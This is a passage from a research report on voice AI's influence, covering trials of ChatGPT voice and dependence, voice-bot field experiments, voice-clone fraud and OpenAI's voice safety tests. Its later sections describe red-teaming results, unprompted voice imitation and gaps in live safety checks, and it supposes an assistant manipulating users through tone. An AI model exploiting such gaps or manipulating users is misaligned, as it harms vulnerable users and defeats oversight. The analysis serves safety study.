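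These results were reported in conflicting ways. The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds* presented voice as a risk for heavy users. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Does AI give you a warm inner glow*, concluded that an AI with a "honeyed voice" seemed to produce the best wellbeing. Even Phang and colleagues wrote, in a single sentence, both that voice users did better after controlling for duration of use and that the difference largely disappeared once duration was taken into account.

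The revised version, published later in 2025, reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions, and it is the better guide. Comparing people who used ChatGPT for equal lengths of time can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the channel may affect how much time they spend.

Suppose that voice has no effect on loneliness but makes every conversation take twice as long. People who would type for 150 minutes a month have an average loneliness score of 2.0, and those who would type for 300 minutes average 2.4. Now compare people who used ChatGPT for 300 minutes. Those in the text group average 2.4, but those in the voice group would have typed for only 150 minutes, so they average 2.0. Voice appears to reduce loneliness by 0.4 points even though it had no effect. Speech does take longer than reading, as Broukhim and colleagues found with chatbot answers, so longer conversations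 could explain at least some of the advantage reported in March.

Another early finding was that people who had high dependence or problematic use at the first measurement, taken after a week of use, improved more with the engaging voice than with text. If the engaging voice made some people more dependent at first and this effect then wore off, their scores would be high after one week and lower after four, and the voice would appear to have reduced a dependence that it had caused. A measurement on the first day would have ruled this out.

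### Time that people chose to spend

In both versions, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever channel they used. Participants chose how much extra to use it, so this is only a correlation.

| Comparison | Randomly assigned? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | Yes | No significant effect |
| Personal, practical or free conversation | Yes | No significant effect |
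| Voice or text at equal duration | Channel yes, duration no | Voice looked better in the March analysis |
| More or less time with the chatbot | No | More time went with worse outcomes |
| More or less trust in the chatbot | No | More trust went with more dependence |

The correlation between total time and the change in socialisation was −0.217, so differences in time account for about 5% of the variation in that change (0.217² ≈ 0.047). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the trial's associations between time and outcomes as small but significant.

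People who socialised less beforehand used the chatbot slightly more (r = −0.09). Their socialisation also tended to rise a little during the month, while that of more sociable people tended to fall (r = −0.069). Adjusting for how much people socialised at the start therefore makes the association between time spent with the chatbot and declining socialisation marginally stronger, at about −0.22. Low socialisation beforehand therefore can't explain why heavy users' social lives worsened.

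Events during the month could still explain it. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT late into the night, without either causing the other. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* describes a study in which students were more likely to start a supportive conversation with a chatbot when they were lonely or in a bad mood. Those who often used chatbots socially did not necessarily become lonelier over time. Heavy use may therefore be partly a response to loneliness, although it could also prolong loneliness by taking time away from other people.

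An engaging voice could also do harm by making people talk for longer. If longer use makes people more dependent, the voice could cause dependence this way even if each minute is no worse than a minute of typing. Random assignment allows a fair test of whether the voice lengthens use. Phang and colleagues report a hint that it does, since the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. But that group was only about 98 people, and one of the nine conditions would have been the most common even if none of them affected use. Speaking the same words also takes longer, so longer use alone would not show that people wanted more of the conversation.

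### Classifying conversations without reading them

OpenAI also studied people using ChatGPT in ordinary life. To protect their privacy, Phang and colleagues used a language model to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. The model first answered five broad questions about each conversation, such as whether the user seemed lonely or dependent. For each yes, it then answered narrower related questions, such as whether the assistant had called the user "honey" or "sweetie". The researchers stored the answers but not the conversations. This took about 36 million classifications.

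In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most of these emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones. Classification errors may have widened this gap, but it is probably too large for them to explain entirely. The standard method counted a cue as present if it was detected in even one message, so long conversations had more chances of a false alarm. If the model wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 39% of fifty-message ones.

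People who use voice may show more emotion because they choose it when they are already emotional, rather than because voice makes them emotional. Someone who wants to convert ounces to grams will probably type, while someone who can't sleep after an argument may prefer to talk. When the four-week trial assigned people to voice or text, most of the gap disappeared, and there was no clear evidence that those assigned to voice showed more emotional cues than those assigned to text. The assistant produced more of these cues in text than in either voice, including the engaging one. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional contact choose voice.

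A comparison of ChatGPT's two voice modes also counts against the idea that expressive speech caused the gap. Emotional cues were slightly more common with the original cascaded mode than with Advanced Voice Mode. However, OpenAI had only recently released Advanced Voice Mode, so users may not yet have got used to it.

Self-selection may not be the whole explanation. The trial gave two-thirds of participants a topic each day, which may have hidden a difference that appears when people choose their own. Among those who did choose, people with the engaging voice made more small talk than the others and asked fewer factual questions. In the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* found that people's preferences moved towards AI and away from humans only when the conversations turned personal. A voice that leads people from factual questions to small talk, and then to confiding,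 could therefore change whether they turn to AI or to other people. Nobody has shown that full sequence, and small talk need not lead to anything personal.

### What happened to the heaviest voice users

OpenAI followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, who spoke mainly English, for up to three months. It defined heavy users as anyone among the mode's 1,000 most active users on any day of the study. Even in this group, most of the cues appeared rarely or never in most people's conversations, but a small minority of people had them in more than half of their conversations.

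Heavy users and other voice users differed less in what they said about themselves. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by a change in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group called it a friend. The survey may have missed many of the people who talked to ChatGPT most, because it appeared only on the website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

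Phang and colleagues took heavy users who were active on at least 14 days and fitted a straight line to the share of each person's conversations that contained a given cue over time. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, though a few people became steadily more emotional. If an expressive voice usually made people more emotionally involved over time, more of the lines should slope upwards.

But people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use. If a crisis had kept someone talking for hours, their later conversations would tend to be calmer regardless of the voice. The analysis also doesn't cover how emotional these people were before they became heavy users. Someone could have grown attached over the summer, entered the study in November and then shown no further change.

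### Credibility and attachment over time

Voice might also make an assistant seem more believable as people get used to it. Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, surveyed active users of conversational AI in four waves, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. According to their conference summary, the survey was part of a year-long project with six rounds of measurement.

Whether people saw the AI as a tool or as a social actor was linked to how credible they found it, through how much they enjoyed it and how intelligent it seemed. In the first wave, social presence was also part of the link. None of these three factors linked voice to credibility. This counts against the idea that a voice makes a machine more believable by making it feel more like a person, though voice could still affect credibility in some other way.

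Klein and Utz also separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person. An enthusiast may enjoy an assistant and believe it in every wave, which produces a correlation even if neither response causes the other. They therefore tested whether people who enjoyed the assistant more than usual in one wave found it more credible than usual in the next, and found no support for any such effect over time. However, participants had chosen whether they mainly typed or talked, and a survey of active users leaves out people who lost faith in the technology and stopped using it.

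Trust changes partly because people learn what a system can do. Said (2026) followed 27 users of My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, for four weeks. The users adjusted their expectations, found better ways to phrase their requests and became more deliberate about when to rely on it. Trust measured on the first day would have reflected their guesses about the chatbot rather than the experience they gained later.

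The evidence on habituation is mixed. In the three-week study that Heyselaar cites, people found a chatbot less likeable with each conversation. But perceived attachment to AI rose significantly in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, a five-week study of 149 people, 89 of whom were encouraged to use one of four commercial AI tools for social and emotional conversations. The results may differ because better chatbots hold people's interest for longer, or because people get bored with small talk sooner than with conversations that help with their problems. Neither study tested whether a voice slows habituation.

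Long-term users of companion apps can remain attached to them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews research on Replika, whose users often described it as a friend. Some found it hard to disengage, and some reported intense loss when the company changed the product. Another study in the review identified "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but had more problematic use. A fall in loneliness therefore doesn't rule out growing dependence. These people had chosen a product designed for companionship, so their experiences don't show how common such attachment is among users of general assistants.

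### Does an engaging voice breed dependence?

The fear is plausible because people can feel closer to a machine that speaks. Limbic, a company that sells AI therapy by voice, reports in *Voice-based AI therapy agents build stronger therapeutic relationships than text-based AI agents* that people formed a stronger bond with its voice agent than with a text one (d = 0.56). But a bond with a therapist can help someone recover and then end, so feeling close to an agent doesn't by itself mean that someone depends on it.

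The four-week trial does not support the fear that a warm voice is dangerous for the average user. The revised analysis found no effect of either voice. Even in the March analysis, heavy users had worse results with the neutral voice, the opposite of what we would expect if warmth were the danger.

The trial can't rule out harm to a small group. Suppose an engaging voice raises dependence by one point on the five-point scale for 2% of users and doesn't affect the rest. The average would rise by only 0.02 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, that is an effect size of 0.025, which would take about 25,000 people per group to detect. The trial had about 327 people per channel, so only six or seven would have been affected. More than 150 million people speak to ChatGPT each week, including those who only dictate, and the same rate would affect more than 3 million of them.

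The trial also predates OpenAI's full-duplex voice, and the researchers picked the voice each participant heard. People who choose a voice they like and keep it for a year may respond more strongly.

Studying existing heavy users would be more efficient than recruiting more and more light ones. A developer could randomly give some heavy users a plainer voice and see whether they talk less, see their friends more or simply switch to typing. Phang and colleagues urge researchers to focus on heavy users, but they also argue that experiments on people's emotional wellbeing require their consent. The people most attached to a particular voice may be the least willing to consent, because they would risk losing it.

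## Field evidence from automated calls and interviews

Companies already use synthetic voices to sell loans, chase debts and interview job applicants. Field experiments on these calls record what people do when their own money or job is at stake. They nearly always compare a synthetic voice with a human caller, because the companies want to know whether software can replace their callers. The results can show where a synthetic voice falls short of a human one and what happens when people learn that a machine is speaking, but without a text version for comparison, they can't show whether a voice adds influence over text.

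### Sales calls before and after disclosure

The best-known experiment is Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), *Machines vs. Humans*. More than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received a short, highly structured sales call offering to renew a loan. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to a human caller or a voice bot. When customers weren't told that the caller was a machine, the bot sold as much as proficient human callers and four times as much as inexperienced ones.

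When the bot identified itself at the start of the call, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%. If ten in a hundred customers bought from the undisclosed bot, about two in a hundred would buy from the disclosed one. By these figures, the disclosed bot did slightly worse than an inexperienced human.

The offer was the same, so the fall in sales must come from what customers believed about the caller. Those who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The voice sounded human enough to convince customers in a short call, but most of its influence depended on their believing it was a person. Disclosing later reduced the loss of sales, but customers who learn that the caller is a machine only after agreeing to buy can't take that into account when deciding.

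The result dates from a time when few people had talked to a capable machine. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly to disclosure, so the effect may have shrunk as such experience spread. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a trial of sales agents on websites, still cites the result as evidence that early disclosure reduces purchases. Both AI agents in that trial identified themselves as AI, so it provides no new estimate of the reduction.

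### A later test with truck drivers

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a Chinese freight platform's bot phoned 11,000 truck drivers about an available load. The researchers randomly assigned the drivers to six versions of the call. In one version, the bot began by introducing itself as the company's AI customer service. Others added interjections ("mm-hmm", "super"), fillers ("so, um", "that, uh") or both.

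With the plain script, roughly 85% of drivers responded and 35% showed an intention to take the load. The table gives the change from those figures in percentage points, based on Xu and colleagues' published regressions.

| Version of the call | Responded | Intended to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
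| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and AI disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure cut the response rate by about 13% in relative terms, far less than the 80% fall in loan sales. It had no detectable effect on how many drivers wanted the load (95% confidence interval about −2.4 to +4.0 percentage points). Perhaps most of the drivers it put off would have turned the load down anyway.

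Several differences could explain why disclosure did so much less harm here. Drivers make their living from loads, and the bot told them a person would discuss the price later. The disclosure was also easy to miss, because the bot called itself "the dispatcher" a few seconds later.

The results for fillers are some of the best field evidence that human-like speech changes how people respond. Interjections and fillers together raised drivers' intention by about 13 points when the bot hadn't identified itself and by about 14 when it had, so these cues seem to work even on people who have just been told they are talking to an AI. Fillers alone did better than the combination by 6 points. However, fillers also change the wording and slow the call down, so the sound may not explain the whole effect. The study also measured what drivers said on the phone, not whether they hauled the load.

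The platform later adopted the human-like speech. Among 572 drivers whom the bot had called both before and after the change, response rose by about 7 points and intention by 12. That suggests the effect persisted outside the trial, though a before-and-after comparison can't separate it from the effects of changes in the freight market.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI can only matter if they would otherwise be mistaken. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with typed conversations, 98% of people who saw no AI label still knew they had been talking to a chatbot. In the same paper, telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce persuasion. It is harder to tell on the phone whether a caller is an AI, especially when the synthetic voice is good. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a field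 trial of whether AI phone agents do better when they also explain why the company uses AI.

### Debt collection

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that uses both human and AI callers to chase missed payments. The AI could understand borrowers' speech and replied from scripts in a voice that people easily recognised as artificial. The records cover more than 22 million overdue cases.

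Each month the lender randomly selected 10% of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42) for the test. Human callers handled half of them throughout, while the AI handled the other half from the second to the fifth day overdue before humans took over. Choi and colleagues analysed borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time, because the lender always gave first-time cases to humans.

Smaller debts allowed a longer comparison, which drew on more than a million cases. The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan with the AI permanently but moved larger ones to humans by the sixth day. Someone who owes 299 yuan should be much like someone who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the cutoff can show the effect of using human callers instead of the AI.

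The table shows how much less the lender collected when it used the AI, in percentage points of the overdue payment, after discounting money that arrived late.

| Days overdue | AI for four days, then humans | AI permanently (small debts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | – |
| 10 | 2 | – |
| 30 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 360 | 0.7 | about 5 |

The estimate of the early gap for small debts is probably too low, because the AI also made the first calls on about 80% of the debts just above the cutoff.

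Human callers recovered most of the money that the AI had failed to collect. The remaining loss was about 8 yuan on the lender's average overdue payment of 1,128 yuan. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, which 60% of the others missed. A first call at a weekend or from an inexperienced human also reduced early repayment, but those losses faded within days or weeks. Choi and colleagues suspect that contact with a machine itself does some lasting damage. However, even the weaker human callers collected far more than the AI, so a human as ineffective as the AI might have done the same harm.

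On the first call that each of the lender's borrowers answered, the AI's calls were 31 seconds shorter than the human callers' after adjusting for the time of day, and the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower. Borrowers were about as likely to hang up on a human as on the AI in the first ten seconds, so these differences weren't simply due to people hanging up when they heard an artificial voice. Borrowers who promised the AI they would pay were also 20 points less likely to do so by the end of the day than those who promised a human. People may feel less bound by a promise to a machine, or less ashamed of breaking one.

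The AI's voice wasn't the only reason it did worse than human callers. The software sorted everything a borrower said into seven categories, so it had little to offer someone with an unusual problem. Humans also called more often, which Choi and colleagues estimate explains about 1.7 of the 8.8 points the AI lost on the first day of calling. The software's limited ability to recognise and understand speech also contributed to the gap. Between August and October 2021, upgrades that mainly improved this ability raised the amount collected in the first five days by 3 points.

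Machines can succeed when they ask people for money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, an AI communicating by text raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. That AI was a modern language model and was asking for a gift, not a debt payment, so the comparison doesn't show that the debt collector would have done better by text.

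### Job interviews

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a newer system, built on a language model, with job applicants, who had strong reasons to cooperate. A recruitment firm in the Philippines was hiring customer service staff for 43 corporate clients. Between March and June 2025, it randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human, one with an AI called Anna, or a choice between the two. Anna identified itself as an AI at the start. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision.

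| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40,103 | 13,557 |
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

Offers rose 12% in relative terms, or about one extra offer per hundred applications (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.6). On the scale used for laboratory experiments, this is an effect size of only about 0.07, which took a very large sample to establish. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse.

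Recruiters made the offers and knew which interviews the AI had conducted, so these outcomes don't mean that Anna persuaded anyone. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The result that concerns influence is how much applicants revealed. The AI covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, against 5.5 for humans, and half of the AI's interviews covered ten or more. Jabarian and Henkel credit the AI's consistency. But human recruiters also ended many more interviews early because an applicant didn't meet a requirement, so some of the extra topics may come from Anna carrying on where a recruiter would have stopped.

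About 5% of applicants in the AI group refused to continue with a machine, and another 7% ran into technical failures. In a survey that only 14% of those invited answered, applicants rated the AI as less natural than a human but about equally comfortable to talk to, and were just as willing to recommend the firm. Fewer applicants reported gender discrimination after an AI interview (3.3%) than after a human one (6.0%). These results suggest that an interviewer doesn't have to sound fully human to get useful answers from people who want a job.

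When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. This may reflect convenience more than trust. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* points out that the AI is always available. If applicants didn't choose in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Applicants already on the phone with the AI could save time by continuing. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm, which had no role in the analysis.

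### What the phone studies say about voice

These four studies differ in country, year and software, so they can't establish when an artificial voice works. The results for the drivers, applicants and debtors fit the idea that it works only when people want what is on offer. The loan customers are an exception, because they turned down an attractive offer once they knew it came from a machine.

The lender could have tested what the voice itself adds by texting the AI's script to half its borrowers and phoning the rest. The nearest evidence is a 2023 study by Laudenbach and Siegel, cited by Choi and colleagues, in which phone calls from bank staff got more late borrowers to pay than letters did, and staff with more likeable voices did especially well. But borrowers who get a call from bank staff also learn that someone there is paying attention to the debt, which they may not learn from an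 automated call.

Callers also have to get people to answer. On the first day of calling, borrowers answered 16.3% of the human callers' attempts and 13.7% of the AI's. Experiments such as the *PNAS* study of male and female AI voices recruit people who have agreed to take the call. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. If so, laboratory results exaggerate what an automated caller could achieve with the public, at least when it calls strangers.

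### Fraud with cloned voices

A caller with a cloned voice that sounds like the listener's daughter gets attention much more easily. This influence is different from that of sounding human, because the listener acts on their trust in the person who seems to be speaking. A forged letter works the same way. Telling the listener that the voice is cloned should remove most of its influence, whereas the truck drivers responded to a bot's "ums" even after it had identified itself. The loan customers fall in between, since they mistook the bot for a person but not for anyone they knew.

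The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first in its annual series to include a section on AI. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the bureau counted 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts reported losses from all internet crime at $20.877 billion, so the complaints involving AI accounted for about 4% of the money lost.

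The $893 million covers fake profiles, identity documents and videos as well as voice cloning. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of it, or 71%, came from investment scams. Some of those scams may have used a celebrity's cloned voice, but the published totals don't separate them. The remaining $261 million covers every other kind of AI fraud, including calls from scammers posing as relatives in trouble.

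The count could be too low or too high. It depends on complaints that mention AI, and a victim who never realised that a voice was synthetic wouldn't mention it. Many victims don't report at all, and the FBI warns that the total may be too low. But a victim may also blame AI for a good human impression over a bad line. Even a perfect count of losses wouldn't show how much voice cloning contributed, because criminals were impersonating relatives in distress long before they could copy a voice. Measuring its contribution would require knowing how often the same story succeeds without a cloned voice.

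### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November, although they could vote in both elections. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, puts the number of calls at 9,581. The political consultant Steve Kramer commissioned the recording, and the FCC fined him $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million (WBUR, 2024).

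The calls imitating Biden's voice also displayed the telephone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was running a campaign to get people to vote for Biden. A voter who believed the message may have trusted the voice, the number or both. The FCC imposed the fine for the misleading number, so it didn't have to show that the voice had changed anyone's behaviour.

Nobody has established how many people stayed at home because of the call. Kramer denied that it had reduced turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily, according to Fortune (2024). But a wide margin doesn't show how many of Biden's supporters failed to vote. Nor does the number of calls show how many people were persuaded, since some calls will have reached an answering machine or nobody. Kramer told investigators that the list contained about 5,000 people. If all of them had heard the message and one in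 twenty had stayed at home because of it, the primary would have lost 250 votes.

Public records of who voted could narrow the range. Researchers could check whether people on the list voted at a lower rate than similar Democrats who weren't on it. The comparison would be imperfect, because Kramer chose people who had voted before and were likely to vote again. It would also measure the effect of the whole call. To isolate the effect of the cloned voice, some voters would have needed to hear the same message in a stranger's voice.

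## Safety tests and safeguards for realtime voice assistants

A company can bar its assistant from copying a real person's voice, which closes off one route to fraud. It also has to control what the assistant says in its own voice, and sometimes stop it mid-sentence. OpenAI's system cards for several of its voice models describe each model's risks, tests and safeguards, and show how the company's methods have changed since 2024.

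### Why speech is harder to check than text

A chatbot can hold back a written reply for a second while another program checks it, or delete a reply that turns out to be harmful. In a live conversation, however, the user hears each word almost as soon as the model produces it. Uberti and Malkani explain that OpenAI's system has to deliver every fragment of audio on schedule, because any delay can become an audible pause.

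People speak about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second. If a safety check takes two seconds to recognise a problem and react, the user hears about

2.5 × 2 = 5 words

before the voice stops. "You should stop taking them" is five words long. Holding the audio back for two seconds would close the gap, but every reply would then arrive two seconds late, and the conversation would lose the quick rhythm that the newest design exists to provide.

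The written messages that parts of OpenAI's safety system rely on can also be wrong at first. According to Uberti and Malkani, the newest message is provisional, and its wording, timing and attributed speaker can change as more audio arrives. A check that used the provisional version might attribute the user's words to the assistant, while a check that waited for the final version might act too late. Uberti and Malkani don't say which version the safety checks use.

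If the assistant makes a sound such as "mm hmm" while the user is talking, the server may not record it as a separate message. This is usually harmless, but a user who says "I might just stop taking the tablets" could hear the sound as agreement, and a check that works only on the messages might miss it.

Even a perfect transcript leaves out tone. "Are you going already?" can be a neutral question or a plea. An assistant that sounded hurt whenever a lonely user said goodnight might keep that person talking, but its transcripts would look the same as a merely polite assistant's.

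### The first safeguards for a speaking ChatGPT

Before releasing GPT-4o's voice in 2024, OpenAI gave early versions to more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a system misbehave. Together they spoke 45 languages. On rare occasions during testing, the model imitated the user's voice without being asked.

OpenAI responded by training the model to use only preset voices, which it had made with actors. It also added a separate program that compares the model's voice with the chosen preset during the conversation and blocks the audio if they don't match. In OpenAI's tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. That percentage would probably be lower in ordinary use, where the model uses the wrong voice less often than in the tests. A false alarm cuts off a harmless conversation, and OpenAI acknowledged that this happened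 more than necessary in languages other than English.

This safeguard is unusual because it works on the sound itself. In nearly all its other voice tests, OpenAI converted written prompts to speech, gave them to the model and graded only a transcript of the reply. The model avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time in speech and 95% in text, so its training to refuse harmful requests had mostly carried over to speech. But OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic prompts might not reflect real intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. It also had anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions, all common in homes, weakened the model's safety.

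OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because hearing such material may be more evocative or harmful than reading it. The safeguard checked a transcript of the user's request for erotic or violent language, so it restricted what the assistant talked about but not how it sounded.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence or religion from their voice, and to hedge when asked about their accent. It then handled 84% of such requests correctly, up from 60%. But this training covers only answers to direct questions. A model could still respond differently to a hesitant speaker without mentioning the hesitation. This is helpful when a tutor slows down for a confused pupil, but a sales assistant could use the same information to push harder.

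OpenAI described the risks of anthropomorphism and emotional reliance but listed no specific safeguard against them. Some early users spoke as if they had formed a bond with the model, for example by telling it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI warned that a human-like voice could lead people to trust false answers. It also thought users might need less human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. An assistant that remembers personal details and completes tasks might make people even more dependent. OpenAI promised further research, and the four-week trial of ChatGPT followed in 2025.

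### What GPT-Live's scores show

For GPT-Live, OpenAI built two sets of tests based on how people use voice. The first used recordings that users had agreed to share, processed to reduce the personal information in them. The second used prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted to synthetic speech. Both sets focus on difficult cases, so the scores don't estimate how often the model fails in everyday use. A score of 0.90 apparently means that 90% of the responses were acceptable.

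| Subject | Real recordings: Advanced Voice Mode | Real recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
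| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

On real recordings, emotional reliance is the only subject on which GPT-Live-1 did worse than its predecessor, with a failure rate of 18% compared with 12%. OpenAI calls this a slight regression and notes that it isn't statistically significant, but the result is hard to interpret because the card doesn't give the number of prompts. In a simple comparison of two percentages, a difference of this size would become significant at about 270 prompts per model, so the test was probably smaller than that. With 100 prompts per model, the 95% confidence interval for the change in failure rate would run from a decrease of 4 percentage points to an increase of 16, so the result would be compatible with no change or with more than twice as many failures.

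By the same calculation, the improvement on self-harm would fall just short of statistical significance if the test used 100 prompts. OpenAI mentions significance only for the two scores that fell (the other was for sexual content in a smaller model), so readers can't tell which gains might be due to chance. The gain on illicit behaviour is large enough to be convincing even if the test was small.

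OpenAI built the test from real recordings, focusing on cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled poorly. This favours the newer model, GPT-Live-1, because even a model that was only equally good overall would probably make different mistakes and so score higher on these cases. GPT-Live-1 still scored lower on emotional reliance, so the decline deserves more attention than its size suggests.

On synthetic speech, the emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI explains that the synthetic prompts test clear, deliberately constructed risks, whereas real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous. For example, a synthetic user might say that the assistant is the only friend they need, while a real user might mention over twenty minutes that she has cancelled dinner, that her sister never listens and that it's nice to talk to someone who does. None of these remarks is alarming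 by itself, so a high score on synthetic prompts is weak evidence that the assistant will respond well in real conversations.

It is also unclear whether the model in the first test received the recordings or only transcripts of them. OpenAI says it transcribed the recordings, generated the model's response and evaluated that response. If the model received only the transcripts, the test used real people's words without their voices.

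Free ChatGPT users get GPT-Live-1 mini by default. On real recordings, it scored 0.78 for emotional reliance, the same as the small model it replaced, and 0.92 for self-harm, compared with 0.96 for the larger model. An average score across all users would need to weight the mini model by its share of users.

Red teamers, including some OpenAI staff, tested GPT-Live once before it had any safety training and twice more as OpenAI improved it. Their tests covered scams, manipulation, impersonation, childlike voices and distorted audio. In the first round, the model already followed policy on voice cloning, so OpenAI concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The company reports that the later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but gives no figures, and the emotional reliance score is a reason for caution.

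These results are for the July models. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) that GPT-Live-1.1 reached ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October and outside developers on 19 November. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for this model. The new model recognises speech more accurately, which should help any safety check that depends on a transcript.

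OpenAI also added a standby mode for developers. If nobody speaks for a set time, between 5 and 60 seconds, the model stops computing but the connection stays open. According to 自由時報, standby costs developers $0.02 a minute instead of $0.05. This makes it cheaper to run an assistant that stays with someone all evening, which could increase its influence if influence depends partly on how much time people spend with a system.

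### Interrupting or ending a conversation

GPT-Live's safety checks can steer the model towards a better answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show written sources of help. In higher-risk cases they can end the call. OpenAI also adapted ChatGPT's existing support for conversations about self-harm to work by voice, including offers of crisis helplines that experts had vetted.

The right response depends on the risk. Hanging up does little harm to someone who wants help making a weapon, but someone who has just admitted to wanting to die could feel rejected, and the assistant can no longer give them a helpline number. Steering is gentler, and the user may not notice it, but it relies on the same model that was about to give the bad answer.

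OpenAI does not report in the GPT-Live card how quickly these checks act, how often they miss something or how often they interrupt a harmless conversation. The red teamers worked without the checks to test the model's own training. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses in the model, but it can't show whether the live checks work.

The checks are best suited to harm that a single sentence can cause, such as dangerous instructions. But much of the influence that worries critics of voice assistants would build up gradually. A warm assistant that encouraged someone to talk for slightly longer each night might never say anything that would justify interrupting it.

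### Teenagers, watermarks and monitoring

OpenAI trained GPT-Live to behave in an age-appropriate way with teenagers. Parents can turn ChatGPT Voice off for their child, and those who have linked their account to the child's may receive a notification if there are signs of possible self-harm. Turning voice off removes every vocal cue, which is more reliable than trying to moderate the tone. It also removes the benefits of voice, such as helping teenagers who struggle to read, and teenagers can still have the same late-night conversations by text.

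Since 31 July 2026, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried a SynthID watermark, a signal in the sound that software can detect. OpenAI offers a public tool for checking audio files and lets other organisations build the check into their own systems. A journalist who received a recording of a politician could use the tool to check whether it came from OpenAI's model. But a recording without a watermark could still be fake, because another company's software might have produced it. A watermark also doesn't help someone on a live call unless their phone or network checks for it. And people who open ChatGPT already know that its voice is artificial, so a watermark is unlikely to change how that voice affects them.

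To detect slower effects, OpenAI planned to measure emotional reliance over the long term after GPT-Live's launch. In a card for one of its text models, OpenAI explains that such monitoring can show how common a problem is and whether users' behaviour is changing, whereas its difficult test conversations are close to a worst case and often very long. An 18% failure rate on hard prompts could mean many bad replies or very few, depending on how often such conversations occur.

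OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes earlier work on such conversations in text. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reports that it reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. Those responses were written, so the work doesn't establish whether the same words would have the right tone when spoken.

Monitoring alone also can't show that a voice caused a change in users, because people who are already emotional seem more likely to choose voice. OpenAI could test for this by launching a new voice gradually, giving it first to a random half of the users who had agreed to take part and comparing the two halves a month later.

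### Tone and persuasion remain untested

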